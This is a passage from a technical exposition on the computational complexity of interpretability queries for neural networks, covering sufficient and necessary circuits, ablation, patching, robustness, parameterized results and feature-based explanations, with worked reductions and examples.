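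A PTAS for circuits would therefore give a PTAS for vertex cover in towns like these. If P ≠ NP, results from the 1990s imply that no such scheme exists, so there is some fixed percentage that no polynomial-time algorithm for circuits can guarantee, although the proof does not give its value.

### Errors of a fixed number of neurons

The vertex cover argument concerns error measured as a percentage of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, such as two. They used a padding argument, which turns an almost optimal answer to a large problem into an optimal answer to a smaller one.

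Suppose an algorithm always finds a circuit with at most d more neurons than the minimum. We can combine d + 1 copies of the clique network so that they share the input neuron but each have their own output neuron. (Adolfi and colleagues only sketch how to connect the copies, and this is one way that works.) A circuit for the combined network has to solve the original problem in every copy. If the circuit has at most d unnecessary neurons, at least one of the d + 1 copies contains none of them, so the part of the circuit in that copy is a minimum circuit. The copy in which the circuit uses the fewest neurons therefore gives a minimum circuit.

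For the 12-neuron network and d = 2, the combined network has three copies of 11 neurons and a shared input neuron, 34 in all. Its minimum circuit has 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 neurons, and the algorithm may return a circuit of up to 24. Without the input neuron, that circuit has at most 23 neurons across the three copies, so at least one copy contains at most seven of them. Adding the input neuron to these gives the triangle circuit of eight.

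The same argument works for errors that grow with the network. If the original network has n neurons, n copies of it have fewer than n² neurons altogether. An algorithm whose error never exceeds the square root of the network's size would make fewer than n errors on the combined network, so it would still solve at least one copy exactly.

### Constant factors

Adolfi and colleagues mark the minimum sufficient circuit as inapproximable in their table of results. The label covers additive error, approximation schemes and three kinds of algorithm that are fast or correct only most of the time, but not an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice, or ten times, as large as necessary.

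Their two constructions cannot rule out every algorithm of this kind. Neither paper mentions this, but it follows from counting neurons. The vertex cover network has V + 2E + 2 neurons, where V is the number of junctions, and its smallest circuit has more than 2E + 2. If every junction has at least one street, V is at most 2E, so an algorithm that returns the entire network stays within a factor of two of the smallest circuit. In the example, the ratio is only 17 to 15.

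In the clique network, let q = k(k−1)/2. Any q edges have at most 2q endpoints, so a circuit built from arbitrary edges has at most 3q + 2 neurons. Every sufficient circuit has at least q edge neurons plus the input and output neurons, so it has at least q + 2 neurons. An arbitrary choice of q edges therefore gives a circuit less than three times the minimum size. In both networks, the neurons every solution needs make up so much of the total that even a very poor choice of the others has little effect on the ratio of the circuit's size to the minimum.

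Later papers prove related results without settling this question. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) concerns how few neurons a network can use to approximate a given function. That network can have new weights, whereas a circuit must use the neurons and weights of an existing network. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) studies a closer problem, finding sets of input features that preserve a network's decision when all other features are set to baseline values, much as ablation sets neurons to zero. For n features and any ε > 0, finding such a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/2, that factor is 100. The result does not directly apply to circuits, because a circuit may also omit neurons deeper in the network and its size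 includes every neuron it keeps.

A small change to the simpler vertex cover network does answer the question. The argument below is not from any of these papers. It starts from the hitting set problem, which can be described as choosing as few people as possible so that every committee includes at least one of them. Vertex cover is the special case in which every committee has two members. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate hitting set within any constant factor unless P = NP.

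Each committee has an output neuron, and each person is represented by a chain of L neurons, each of which copies the activation of the one before. The first neuron in every chain receives the input 1, and the last feeds the outputs of that person's committees. An output neuron gives 1 if at least one complete chain reaches it. Removing any neuron from a chain breaks it, so including a person adds L neurons to the circuit. With m committees and h people in the smallest hitting set, the smallest circuit has 1 + m + Lh neurons. If L is large, the m output neurons are a small part of this total, so including more people than necessary increases the circuit's size almost in proportion.

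Suppose an algorithm always came within a factor of 10 of the smallest circuit. Set L = 9(m + 1). If the circuit it returns contains t complete chains, then

1 + m + Lt ≤ 10(1 + m + Lh)

and subtracting 1 + m from both sides gives

Lt ≤ 9(1 + m) + 10Lh = L + 10Lh.

Dividing by L gives t ≤ 10h + 1 ≤ 11h, so the algorithm would approximate hitting set within a factor of 11, which is impossible unless P = NP. The same argument works for any other constant, with a longer chain. So unless P = NP, no constant-factor algorithm exists for the smallest sufficient circuit either, at least for networks with several outputs.

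The chains make these networks very deep. For a factor of 10 and 100 committees, the network needs 909 hidden layers. The chains are needed only because a circuit's size includes the output neurons, which every circuit must contain. If size counts only hidden neurons, each person needs one neuron, the smallest circuit has exactly h hidden neurons, and one hidden layer is enough.

The same idea works for networks with a single output if circuits must be connected end to end. The construction starts from the five-layer vertex cover network, replaces streets with committees, and puts a chain in front of each NOT neuron that stands for a person. Without the connectedness rule, the argument does not settle the single-output case.

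### Counting sufficient circuits

The number of small sufficient circuits would indicate how likely a heuristic is to find one, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-complete. An efficient algorithm for a #P-complete problem would also give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

The proof follows from the clique network, where cliques of size k correspond one-to-one with circuits within the limit u. Counting these circuits is therefore the same as counting cliques, which is #P-complete. The example has one triangle and one circuit of at most eight neurons. Adding an edge between B and D creates a second triangle, BCD, and therefore a second circuit. No circuit in this network can be smaller than u, so the count is the same whether it includes circuits of exactly that size, of at most that size, or only subset-minimal ones.

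Counting all subset-minimal circuits, whatever their size, is also #P-complete. This proof uses the vertex cover network, in which these circuits correspond to vertex covers with no unnecessary guards. The example has five such covers: BCD, BCE, ACD, ACE and ABD. Finding one is easy. We can start with a guard at every junction and remove unnecessary guards one at a time until every remaining guard is needed.

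An estimate might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether small circuits are common. But estimating the number of circuits within a size limit to within some fixed factor is still NP-hard, because the estimate would have to distinguish zero from one, which would reveal whether any such circuit exists. That argument doesn't apply to subset-minimal circuits of any size, since every network has at least one. The theorem rules out counting these exactly and efficiently, but a fast algorithm might still be able to estimate their number.

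## Ablation, patching, necessary circuits and redundancy

A sufficient circuit runs without the rest of the network. The remaining queries concern what happens when someone removes neurons from the full network, fixes their values or overwrites them, and how many neurons the network can lose before its output changes.

### Ablation

The bounded ablation query for one input reads:

- Given: an MLP M, an input x and a whole number u.
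- Find: a set S of at most u neurons such that M without S gives a different output on x, or report that none exists.

S may not contain output neurons, and at least one path from input to output must survive. The query models a common experiment, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), in which researchers ablate components one at a time to see which contribute to a behavior. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that some researchers also ablate chosen parts of a circuit to change what a model does. But testing components one at a time can miss a set such as {a, b} in the toy network, where each neuron backs up the other on (1, 1, 1).

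Checking a proposed set takes one run of the reduced network, so the query is in NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete. One of their two reductions starts from the dominating set problem, which is to choose as few people as possible so that everybody else is a friend of at least one of them. The network's first layer has a neuron for each person, whose activation is always 1. The second layer has an AND neuron for each person, which is active only if the neurons of that person and all their friends are active. The third layer has a NOT neuron for each AND neuron, and the output is 1 only if every NOT neuron is active.

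At first all the AND neurons are active, so the output is 0. To turn the output on, we must silence every AND neuron, and removing any input of an AND neuron silences it. Removing an AND neuron directly is never better than removing the same person's first-layer neuron, which also silences it, so we can consider only first-layer removals. For each person, these must include the neuron of that person or a friend. If we read the earlier graph, with edges AB, BC, CA, CD and DE, as a list of friendships, removing C silences the AND neurons of A, B, C and D. E's AND neuron depends only on D and E, so silencing it requires a second removal, such as D. No single neuron is enough, so the smallest ablation set has two of the network's 16 neurons.

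In the global version, a single set must change the output on every possible input. The network above ignores its input, so a set that works for one input works for all, and the global query is also NP-hard. The query is in Σ₂ᵖ because it has the form "there is a set such that for every input a quick check passes". It is not known whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Networks that ignore their input can't be used to prove completeness, because checking a single input is enough for them. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the gap they proved between local and global sufficient circuits also exists for their other queries.

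This proof excludes more kinds of approximation than the proofs for sufficient circuits do. In the networks used in those proofs, neurons that every solution needs made up most of the total. Here the ablation set is exactly as large as the dominating set, so an algorithm that approximated one within a factor of ten would do the same for the other. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor unless FPT = W[1]. Older results on dominating set give the same conclusion from the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. The theorem excludes both multiplicative and additive error, although their overview describes the excluded error as additive. Every ablation set has at least one neuron, so an algorithm that was never more than d neurons above the minimum would be within a factor of d + 1.

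### Clamping and patching

A clamping query is the same except that it holds the chosen neurons at a given value r. Clamping at r = 0 is ablation, so the network above also shows that clamping is NP-hard and has no constant-factor approximation.

For r = 1, Adolfi and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer. It has an input neuron for each vertex of a graph, a hidden neuron for each edge, and an output that turns on when k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active. Large negative biases keep the vertex neurons at 0 on every input. Clamping the k vertex neurons of a clique to 1 turns the output on. The proof does not cover clamping edge neurons directly. When k = 3, clamping any three edge neurons to 1 turns the output on, even if their edges don't form a triangle. The theorem still holds, because this shortcut takes more than k neurons when k is 4 or more, and cliques of three are easy to find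 anyway.

The patching query reads:

- Given: an MLP M, an input y, a list of inputs X and a whole number u.
- Find: a set S of at most u hidden neurons such that, when S has its activations from y, the network gives y's output on every input in X, or report that none exists.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two directions of patching. Noising inserts activations from a corrupted text into a run on the original text, and denoising restores original activations in a run on the corrupted text. Most work on circuit discovery uses noising. The query covers both directions, depending on which text serves as y.

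Under the formal definition, all neurons outside S keep their activations from x. Taken literally, this would stop a patch in an early layer from reaching the output. In the proof, later neurons instead recompute their activations, as they do in real experiments.

The proof reuses the friendship network and adds a layer that copies the inputs. The network outputs 0 on x, where every input is 1, and outputs 1 on y, where every input is 0. Patching a person's copy neuron changes it from 1 to 0, which has the same effect as removing it, so patching C and D is enough in the example. The sizes again match exactly, which rules out efficient approximation within any constant factor. The query is NP-complete for a given list of inputs.

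Global patching is NP-hard, as Adolfi and colleagues state, and it is in Σ₂ᵖ. Their hardness proof fails, however, because they modify the network so that the copy neurons always have activation 1. The neurons then have activation 1 on y too, so patching changes nothing. The original network proves hardness without this modification, because a patch that silences every AND neuron when all inputs are 1 also does so when some of them are 0.

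### Necessary circuits

A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. The definition has to exclude input and output neurons because every sufficient circuit contains them, so the output neuron alone would otherwise always be a necessary circuit. Adolfi and colleagues do not state this exclusion, but they rely on it in their proof.

They start from the hitting set problem, in which every committee must include at least one of the chosen people. Suppose Ann and Bo form one committee, Bo, Cy and Di a second, and Ann and Di a third. The network has an "element" neuron for each person and a "set" neuron for each committee:

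Ann = Bo = Cy = Di = 1
K₁ = relu(Ann + Bo − 1)
K₂ = relu(Bo + Cy + Di − 2)
K₃ = relu(Ann + Di − 1)
output = 1 if K₁ + K₂ + K₃ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The single input neuron always has activation 1 and brings the total to nine neurons. Each set neuron is an AND gate, active only if all of its members are. (The paper's biases for these neurons are too low by one, which would keep them at 0.) Any active set neuron turns the output on, so there are three subset-minimal sufficient circuits, one for each committee. If we list only hidden neurons, they are {Ann, Bo, K₁}, {Bo, Cy, Di, K₂} and {Ann, Di, K₃}. Adding other neurons to these gives 33 sufficient circuits in all, and a necessary circuit must share at least one neuron with each of them.

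| Neurons removed | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | Output | Minimal circuits left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {Bo, Cy, Di, K₂} |
| Bo, Cy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | {Ann, Di, K₃} |
| Ann, Bo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Bo, K₃ | 0 | 0 | removed | 0 | none |

Suppose a group of people, such as Ann and Bo, includes a member of every committee. Their neurons then include at least one from each of the three minimal circuits. Every sufficient circuit contains one of these minimal circuits, so the neurons form a necessary circuit of the same size as the group.

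Suppose we have a necessary circuit, such as {Bo, K₃}. We can replace each set neuron with any member of the corresponding committee, for example K₃ with Di. The result still overlaps every minimal circuit and is no larger. It contains only people, so it is a hitting set. No single person serves on all three committees, so the smallest necessary circuit has two neurons.

The local query is therefore NP-hard. Since the sizes match, a constant-factor approximation for necessary circuits would give one for hitting set, which is impossible unless P = NP.

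### Why necessity needs a second quantifier

One can confirm that S is an ablation set by removing it and running the network once, so the ablation query has the form "there is a set S that passes a quick check". Confirming that S is necessary requires ruling out every sufficient circuit that avoids S. The necessity query therefore has the form "there is a set S such that, for every circuit C, a quick check passes", which puts it in Σ₂ᵖ.

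The components outside S together form a circuit that avoids S, so every necessary circuit is also an ablation set. The converse fails when components cancel. In the earlier example, node A performs a task and two other nodes add −1 and +1 to its result. Removing the −1 node makes the output wrong, so that node is an ablation set. It isn't a necessary circuit, because A alone is still sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) follows the common practice of calling a component necessary when performance drops without it, but such a drop shows only that the component is an ablation set.

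If the test of faithfulness is monotonic, the second quantifier is unnecessary. When the circuit of all components outside S fails the test, every smaller circuit outside S also fails, so one check is enough. Necessary circuits are then the same as the blocking sets of Hadad and colleagues. In experiments on small vision networks, they listed blocking sets of up to three components and computed the smallest set that shares a component with each. Some circuits found by greedy search were exactly this size, and therefore as small as possible, so small blocking sets occur in trained networks.

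The committee network is also monotonic, since adding a neuron never turns its output off. The reduction therefore proves only NP-hardness. A proof that the query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete would need networks whose components can cancel each other's effects.

Adolfi and colleagues define the global query in two nonequivalent ways. S must overlap every circuit that is sufficient for all inputs in the main text, but every circuit that is sufficient for at least one input in the appendix. The only globally sufficient circuit in the toy network is {a, b}, so {a} is necessary by the first definition. No set is necessary by the second, because the network outputs 0 on (0, 0, 0) even without its hidden neurons. The second definition puts the query in Σ₂ᵖ. The first has a third layer of quantifiers ("there is a set such that, for every circuit that avoids it, there is an input on which the circuit fails"),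 which suggests a class one level higher. Both versions are NP-hard, because the committee network ignores its input and the two definitions therefore agree on it.

### Robustness

Networks often compensate for damage. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists this "hydra effect", or backup behavior, among the counterintuitive results of patching. The robustness query measures the extent of this compensation by testing whether the output stays the same when any group of up to k neurons in a set H is removed.

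A single harmful removal proves that the answer is "no", so the query is in coNP. If H is the whole network, the query is the ablation query with the answers reversed, because the network is robust to k removals exactly when it has no ablation set of at most k neurons. Local robustness is therefore coNP-complete, although it is manageable when H is small. The largest k for which the network is robust is one less than the size of its smallest ablation set. In the friendship example that set has two neurons, so the network is robust to any one removal.

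Adolfi and colleagues place global robustness in Π₂ᵖ and prove it coNP-hard, but the definition implies a stronger result. The output must stay the same for every removal and every input, so one input and one set of at most k neurons whose removal changes the output are enough to disprove global robustness. The problem is therefore coNP-complete as well.

The paper's overview leaves open whether robustness can be approximated, but its appendix partly resolves this. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the largest k to within a fixed additive error, or even an error that grows more slowly than every power of the network's size. Estimating the largest k within a constant factor is also NP-hard, though the paper doesn't include this result. Adding one to such an estimate would give an estimate of the size of the smallest dominating set within the same factor, which is NP-hard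 to compute.

### Overview of the circuit queries

The table gives the results Adolfi and colleagues report. Cells marked "open" are questions they leave undecided. The last column lists what their individual theorems rule out for polynomial-time algorithms, assuming P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1].

| Query | Given inputs | All inputs | Approximation excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Fixed additive error; PTAS |
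| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Open |
| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open | Not applicable |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open | Not applicable |
| Counting sufficient circuits within a size limit | #P-complete | #P-hard | Not applicable |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Any constant factor |
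| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Any constant factor |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Any constant factor |
| Quasi-minimal patching | Polynomial time | Open | Not applicable |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Any constant factor |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | Open in the overview; additive error in the appendix |
| Gnostic neurons | Polynomial time | Open | Not applicable |

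For the hard queries, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out the three kinds of algorithm that are only usually fast or only usually correct. They only sketch the proof, which relies on further conjectures about complexity classes.

The yes/no question in the second row is equivalent to the one in the first, because every sufficient circuit of at most u neurons contains a subset-minimal one. Its global version is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The third row remains open. A circuit of that type always exists, but deleting neurons one at a time can fail to find one when components cancel.

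## Restrictions and weaker questions that have efficient algorithms

An NP-hardness proof is about the set of all networks, but an engineer may only care about shallow networks or tiny circuits. Parameterized complexity is the study of whether such restrictions make a problem easier. If a query is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the depth, for example, the exponential part of its running time depends only on the depth.

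A weaker positive result is membership in the class XP, where the running time is polynomial for each fixed value of the parameter but the exponent grows with the parameter. Brute-force search for a sufficient circuit is an example, with circuit size as the parameter. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion sets of five neurons, and doubling the network multiplies that number by about 32. Some problems are NP-hard for some constant value of the parameter, so they are not in XP unless P = NP. For example, map coloring is NP-hard with three colors.

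### What the clique network rules out

Adolfi and colleagues consider seven quantities, each measured for both the network and the requested circuit: the number of layers, the width of the widest layer, the total number of neurons, the number of inputs, the number of outputs, the largest weight and the largest bias. Their reduction from the clique problem turns a search for k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other into a search for a circuit. Most of the seven quantities stay small in the network that the reduction builds.

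| Quantity | Value in the clique network | For k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 4 |
| Inputs and outputs | 1 of each | 1 of each |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring its sign | k(k−1)/2 − 1 | 44 |
| Width of the requested circuit | k(k−1)/2 | 45 |
| Size of the requested circuit | k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 | 57 |
| Width of the network | number of vertices or edges | no limit |
| Neurons in the network | vertices + edges + 2 | no limit |

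Every quantity in the table except the last two is a constant or depends only on k. An algorithm that was FPT in all of these quantities together would therefore find cliques in FPT time, which is impossible unless FPT = W[1]. This also rules out an algorithm that is FPT in any one of them, because an algorithm that is fast whenever the depth is small, for example, is also fast when the depth and the circuit are both small. The problem stays hard for shallow networks and small circuits because there can still be many neurons to choose from.

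Ablation, clamping and necessary circuits are W[1]-hard when parameterized by depth and the size of the requested set together, and patching is W[2]-hard. Robustness is coW[1]-hard, where coW[1] is the class of complements of W[1] problems. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the decision. Finding a small one is W[1]-hard when parameterized by its size, even in networks with one hidden layer.

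### Small networks and small sets of suspects

The sufficient circuit query is FPT for the total number of neurons n, because an algorithm can try all 2ⁿ subsets. It is also FPT for depth and width together, since the number of neurons is at most their product. A network with five layers of six neurons has about a billion subsets, and a computer can try them all. But trained networks usually have hundreds or thousands of neurons in a single layer, which is too many for this method. Searching over larger components, such as attention heads, can still leave too many subsets to try. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

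Robustness has a more useful parameter, the size of the chosen set H from which neurons can be removed. For one input, an algorithm can run the network once for every subset of H. If H has 20 neurons, that takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is. A researcher who suspects that a few attention heads compensate for each other's removal could realistically test all combinations of them.

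Adolfi and colleagues write that checking robustness over all possible inputs is also FPT when H is small, but their table of results lists it as FPT only when the number of input neurons is small as well. The table is correct, because a fast test for even a single neuron would solve 3-SAT. Suppose a network evaluates a 3-SAT formula and ANDs the result with a neuron g that is always 1. Removing g makes the output 0 on every input, so the network is robust to losing g only if no assignment satisfies the formula.

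### Narrow networks

The clique network is very wide, but narrow networks are no easier if they can be arbitrarily deep. The argument for this is not in any of these papers. It uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive whole numbers in a given list add up to exactly a target T. This problem is NP-complete when the numbers can have many digits.

If the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and T = 12, appending −5 makes all four add up to 12. A network with three neurons in each hidden layer can add them one after another. One neuron holds the running total, one contributes the next number, and one carries a constant 1 for later layers to use. One output neuron tests whether the final total is at least 12 and the other tests whether it is at most 12, so both give 1 only if the total is exactly 12.

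The whole network passes both tests. Removing any hidden neuron loses at least one of the numbers. If −5 still contributes but another number is missing, the total is below 12. A smaller sufficient circuit must therefore lose −5, and its remaining numbers must add up to 12, as 3 and 9 do. If T were 11, the appended number would be −6, and no smaller circuit would work, because no selection from 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11.

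Deciding whether any circuit smaller than the whole network is sufficient is therefore NP-hard at width three. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size would solve subset sum, because it would return the whole network exactly when no smaller circuit works. No such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which settles a question that Adolfi and colleagues left open, at least for networks with two outputs.

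The proof relies on neurons that hold large numbers. If every activation is 0 or 1, a layer of w neurons has only 2ʷ possible patterns, so an algorithm can go through the layers in order and record the fewest neurons that produce each pattern. This takes roughly 4ʷ steps per layer, or about a million for w = 10, so finding the smallest sufficient circuit in such networks is FPT for the width. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for SHAP scores, which divide the credit for a decision among the input features. In binarized networks, whose activations take only two values, computing the scores is hard even at constant depth, but it takes polynomial time for any fixed width and is FPT for the width and the sparsity of the connections together.

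### Few inputs

The number of input variables is a natural parameter for questions about every possible input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network with d real-valued input variables ever produces a positive output. Checking that a circuit agrees with its network on every input involves questions of this kind.

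ReLU neurons divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function, which is easy to maximize. An algorithm can therefore maximize the output over each region in turn and take the largest result. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden layers of n neurons each, has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are about 10,000 regions for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten.

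Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard for the parameter d, so each additional layer moves it up one level in the W hierarchy. The result for one hidden layer holds even if each hidden neuron has only a few nonzero weights. With a single input, the problem is still NP-hard when the depth can grow. Their argument that going through the regions is essentially the fastest possible method relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture about 3-SAT that OpenAI's algorithm refuted in October 2026. The W-hardness proofs do not use this hypothesis.

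Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether some input between 0 and 1 makes a one-input network produce a required output is NP-complete even at width four. The problem takes polynomial time at width one, and widths two and three remain open.

The proof encodes an entire truth assignment as one number. Each variable becomes a digit in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The network extracts the digits one at a time and checks the clauses of a 3-SAT formula. The unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps in which the network's output can change gradually. Binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. Another part of the network detects inputs that are not close to any valid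 code.

### Quasi-minimal circuits by repeated halving

Since restricting the network helps so little, Adolfi and colleagues also weaken the question and ask only for a quasi-minimal circuit, with one known breaking point. Their algorithm finds one in polynomial time:

1. Put the neurons in any order, for example from the least to the most important according to some heuristic.
2. Consider the sequence of circuits that results from removing the first neuron, then the first two, and so on. The whole network works, and the circuit with everything removed does not.
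3. Test the circuit halfway between a working one and a broken one. If it works, it replaces the working one. Otherwise it replaces the broken one.
4. Repeat step 3 until the two circuits are neighbors in the sequence. The working one is the answer, and the neuron that separates them is the breaking point.

With 1,000 neurons, the distance between the two circuits falls from 1,000 to 1 in ten evaluations.

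Halving usually requires a sequence that changes only once from working to broken. Here, cancellation can make circuits fail and then work again as more neurons disappear. The six-node XOR network from the discussion of minimality is an example. Its output is x₂, and removing its nodes in the order v₆, v₂, v₃, v₁, v₄, v₅ gives this sequence:

| Nodes removed | Nodes left | Output | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|
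| 0 | all six | x₂ | yes |
| 1 | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | x₂ | yes |
| 2 | v₁, v₃, v₄, v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | no |
| 3 | v₁, v₄, v₅ | x₂ | yes |
| 4 | v₄, v₅ | 0 | no |
| 5 | v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | no |
| 6 | none | 0 | no |

The algorithm first tests the circuit with three nodes removed, which works, and then the one with four removed, which doesn't. It returns {v₁, v₄, v₅} with v₁ as the breaking point. It never tests the earlier circuit that fails, and it doesn't need to, because one end of the search interval always works and the other is always broken. Somewhere between them, a working circuit must be followed by a broken one. The algorithm finds one such place, even if there are several.

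The size of the returned circuit depends heavily on the order in which nodes are removed. If the nodes are removed in order from v₁ to v₆, every circuit in the sequence except the whole network is broken. The algorithm then returns all six nodes, although v₁ alone would have been enough. A good heuristic for the order makes small circuits more likely, but the theorem gives no guarantee about size.

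Assuming that the last circuit is broken can also cause a problem. If the network outputs 0 on the given input, an output neuron with no inputs may also output 0. In that case, the only breaking point is the output neuron itself, and finding it teaches us nothing about the behavior.

With more computation, one can find a locally minimal circuit, which has the stronger property that every neuron is a breaking point. The algorithm tries removing each neuron in turn. When the circuit still works without a neuron, the algorithm leaves that neuron out and tries all the remaining ones again, until none can be removed. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about 500,000 evaluations. Finding a subset-minimal circuit is hard, by the subset sum argument.

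Halving also works for patching. The search starts with every hidden neuron patched with its activation from the input y, which produces y's output. It then restores the original activations in order. It ends with a set of patched neurons and one neuron in that set whose restoration undoes the effect on at least one input. For circuits that must work on all inputs, ten tests would still be enough for 1,000 neurons, but each test would be coNP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues leave the complexity of that version open.

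### Neurons selective for a concept

Gnostic neurons, which reach a threshold on every input in one list (such as pictures with dogs) and on none in another (pictures without dogs), are also easy to find. An algorithm runs the network once on each input and checks each neuron separately against the threshold. For 1,000 neurons and 200 pictures, this takes 200 runs and at most 200,000 comparisons.

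The search is easy because each neuron can be checked separately, without trying combinations. One can also require that switching a neuron off changes the network's behavior, which takes a few more runs per neuron. But the method misses concepts that only a combination of neurons represents, and a neuron that passes the test on 200 pictures may respond differently to the next one.

### Explanations of trees, rules and ensembles

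Parameters have been more useful for explaining simpler models. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and ensembles, in which several models vote. Its algorithms can inspect the model itself, whereas 2023 work by some of the same researchers used only samples of a model's decisions. The paper covers sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, which are sets of features that can flip the decision if they change. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) adds ensembles of linear models and neural networks.

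| Model | What is small | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | Nothing | Subset-minimal explanations take polynomial time; a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard |
| One decision tree | The explanation | A minimum sufficient reason is in XP but W[1]-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | The number of trees | Subset-minimal explanations are in XP but not FPT, unless FPT = W[1] |
| Ensemble of trees | Each tree | Hard even at constant size |
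| Ensemble of trees | The number of trees and each tree | FPT |
| List of rules | The number of rules | FPT |
| List of rules | Each rule and the explanation | FPT for contrastive explanations; hard for sufficient reasons |
| Ensemble of linear models | The number of models | Hard with two models |
| Ensemble of neural networks | The number of networks | Hard with one network |

In a single decision tree, an algorithm can easily check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by deleting the branches that contradict their values and checking whether all the remaining leaves give the same decision. Starting with all features and dropping unnecessary ones gives a subset-minimal reason. This greedy method works because adding a feature to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. It can fail for circuits, which can lack this property.

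An algorithm can combine several decision trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, continuing with the remaining trees, and labeling each final leaf with the majority vote. Three trees with 100 leaves each produce at most a million leaves, but ten such trees can produce 10²⁰. Because the exponent grows with the number of trees, this is only an XP algorithm in that number. If the number of leaves per tree is capped, the size of the combined tree depends only on the number of trees, and the problem becomes FPT. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

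Linear models behave very differently. Finding a minimum sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a single linear model, but with two models even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. The hardness again comes from subset sum, because two linear models can test whether a weighted sum equals T, with one testing whether it is at least T and the other whether it is at most T. With five models, finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

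The FPT algorithm for rules resembles the one for posting guards at junctions. In a rule list, the first rule that applies determines the decision. To flip the decision, the algorithm picks a target rule with the opposite decision, anywhere in the list, and changes the features that keep it from applying. If an earlier rule still applies, one of that rule's features must change too, so the algorithm tries each in turn. With at most three features per rule and five changes, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 branches for each target rule.

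### Networks that resemble trees

Most of the FPT results for ensembles and rule lists follow from a general theorem about networks of logic gates. The gates may be AND, OR and NOT, plus a constant number of gates that count votes. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that all four of their explanation problems are FPT for these networks when the parameter is rank-width, which is small whenever a related measure, treewidth, is small. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a loop has 2, and a graph with an edge between every pair of its n vertices has n − 1.

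The proof expresses the definition of an explanation as a fixed-length logical formula, then uses a known algorithm that finds the smallest sets satisfying such a formula on graphs of low rank-width. The theorem covers decision trees with few leaves of one kind, because such a tree translates into a circuit with one gate for each of those leaves, and the graph becomes a tree when these gates are removed.

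The theorem does not carry over to neural networks, whose neurons add weighted numbers instead of combining bits. The subset sum network has treewidth at most 5 because it has only three neurons per layer, but finding a smaller sufficient circuit in it is still NP-hard. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) uses low treewidth to train networks with linear activations, not to find circuits in them. An FPT algorithm for finding circuits in ReLU networks would need limits on both the numbers that neurons can hold and how the neurons connect.

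## Explaining a decision by input features

A circuit explains an output by the network's internal parts, but one can also explain it by the input features it depends on. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal whose classifier rejects a paper. The editor could give the author a sufficient reason, such as that the classifier rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. Or the editor could give a contrastive reason, such as that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have changed the verdict.

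For a model f and an input x, a set S of features is a sufficient reason if f gives the output f(x) on every input that agrees with x on S. S is a contrastive reason if changing only features in S can change the output. Smaller sets are more informative in both cases. The set of all features, for example, is always a sufficient reason.

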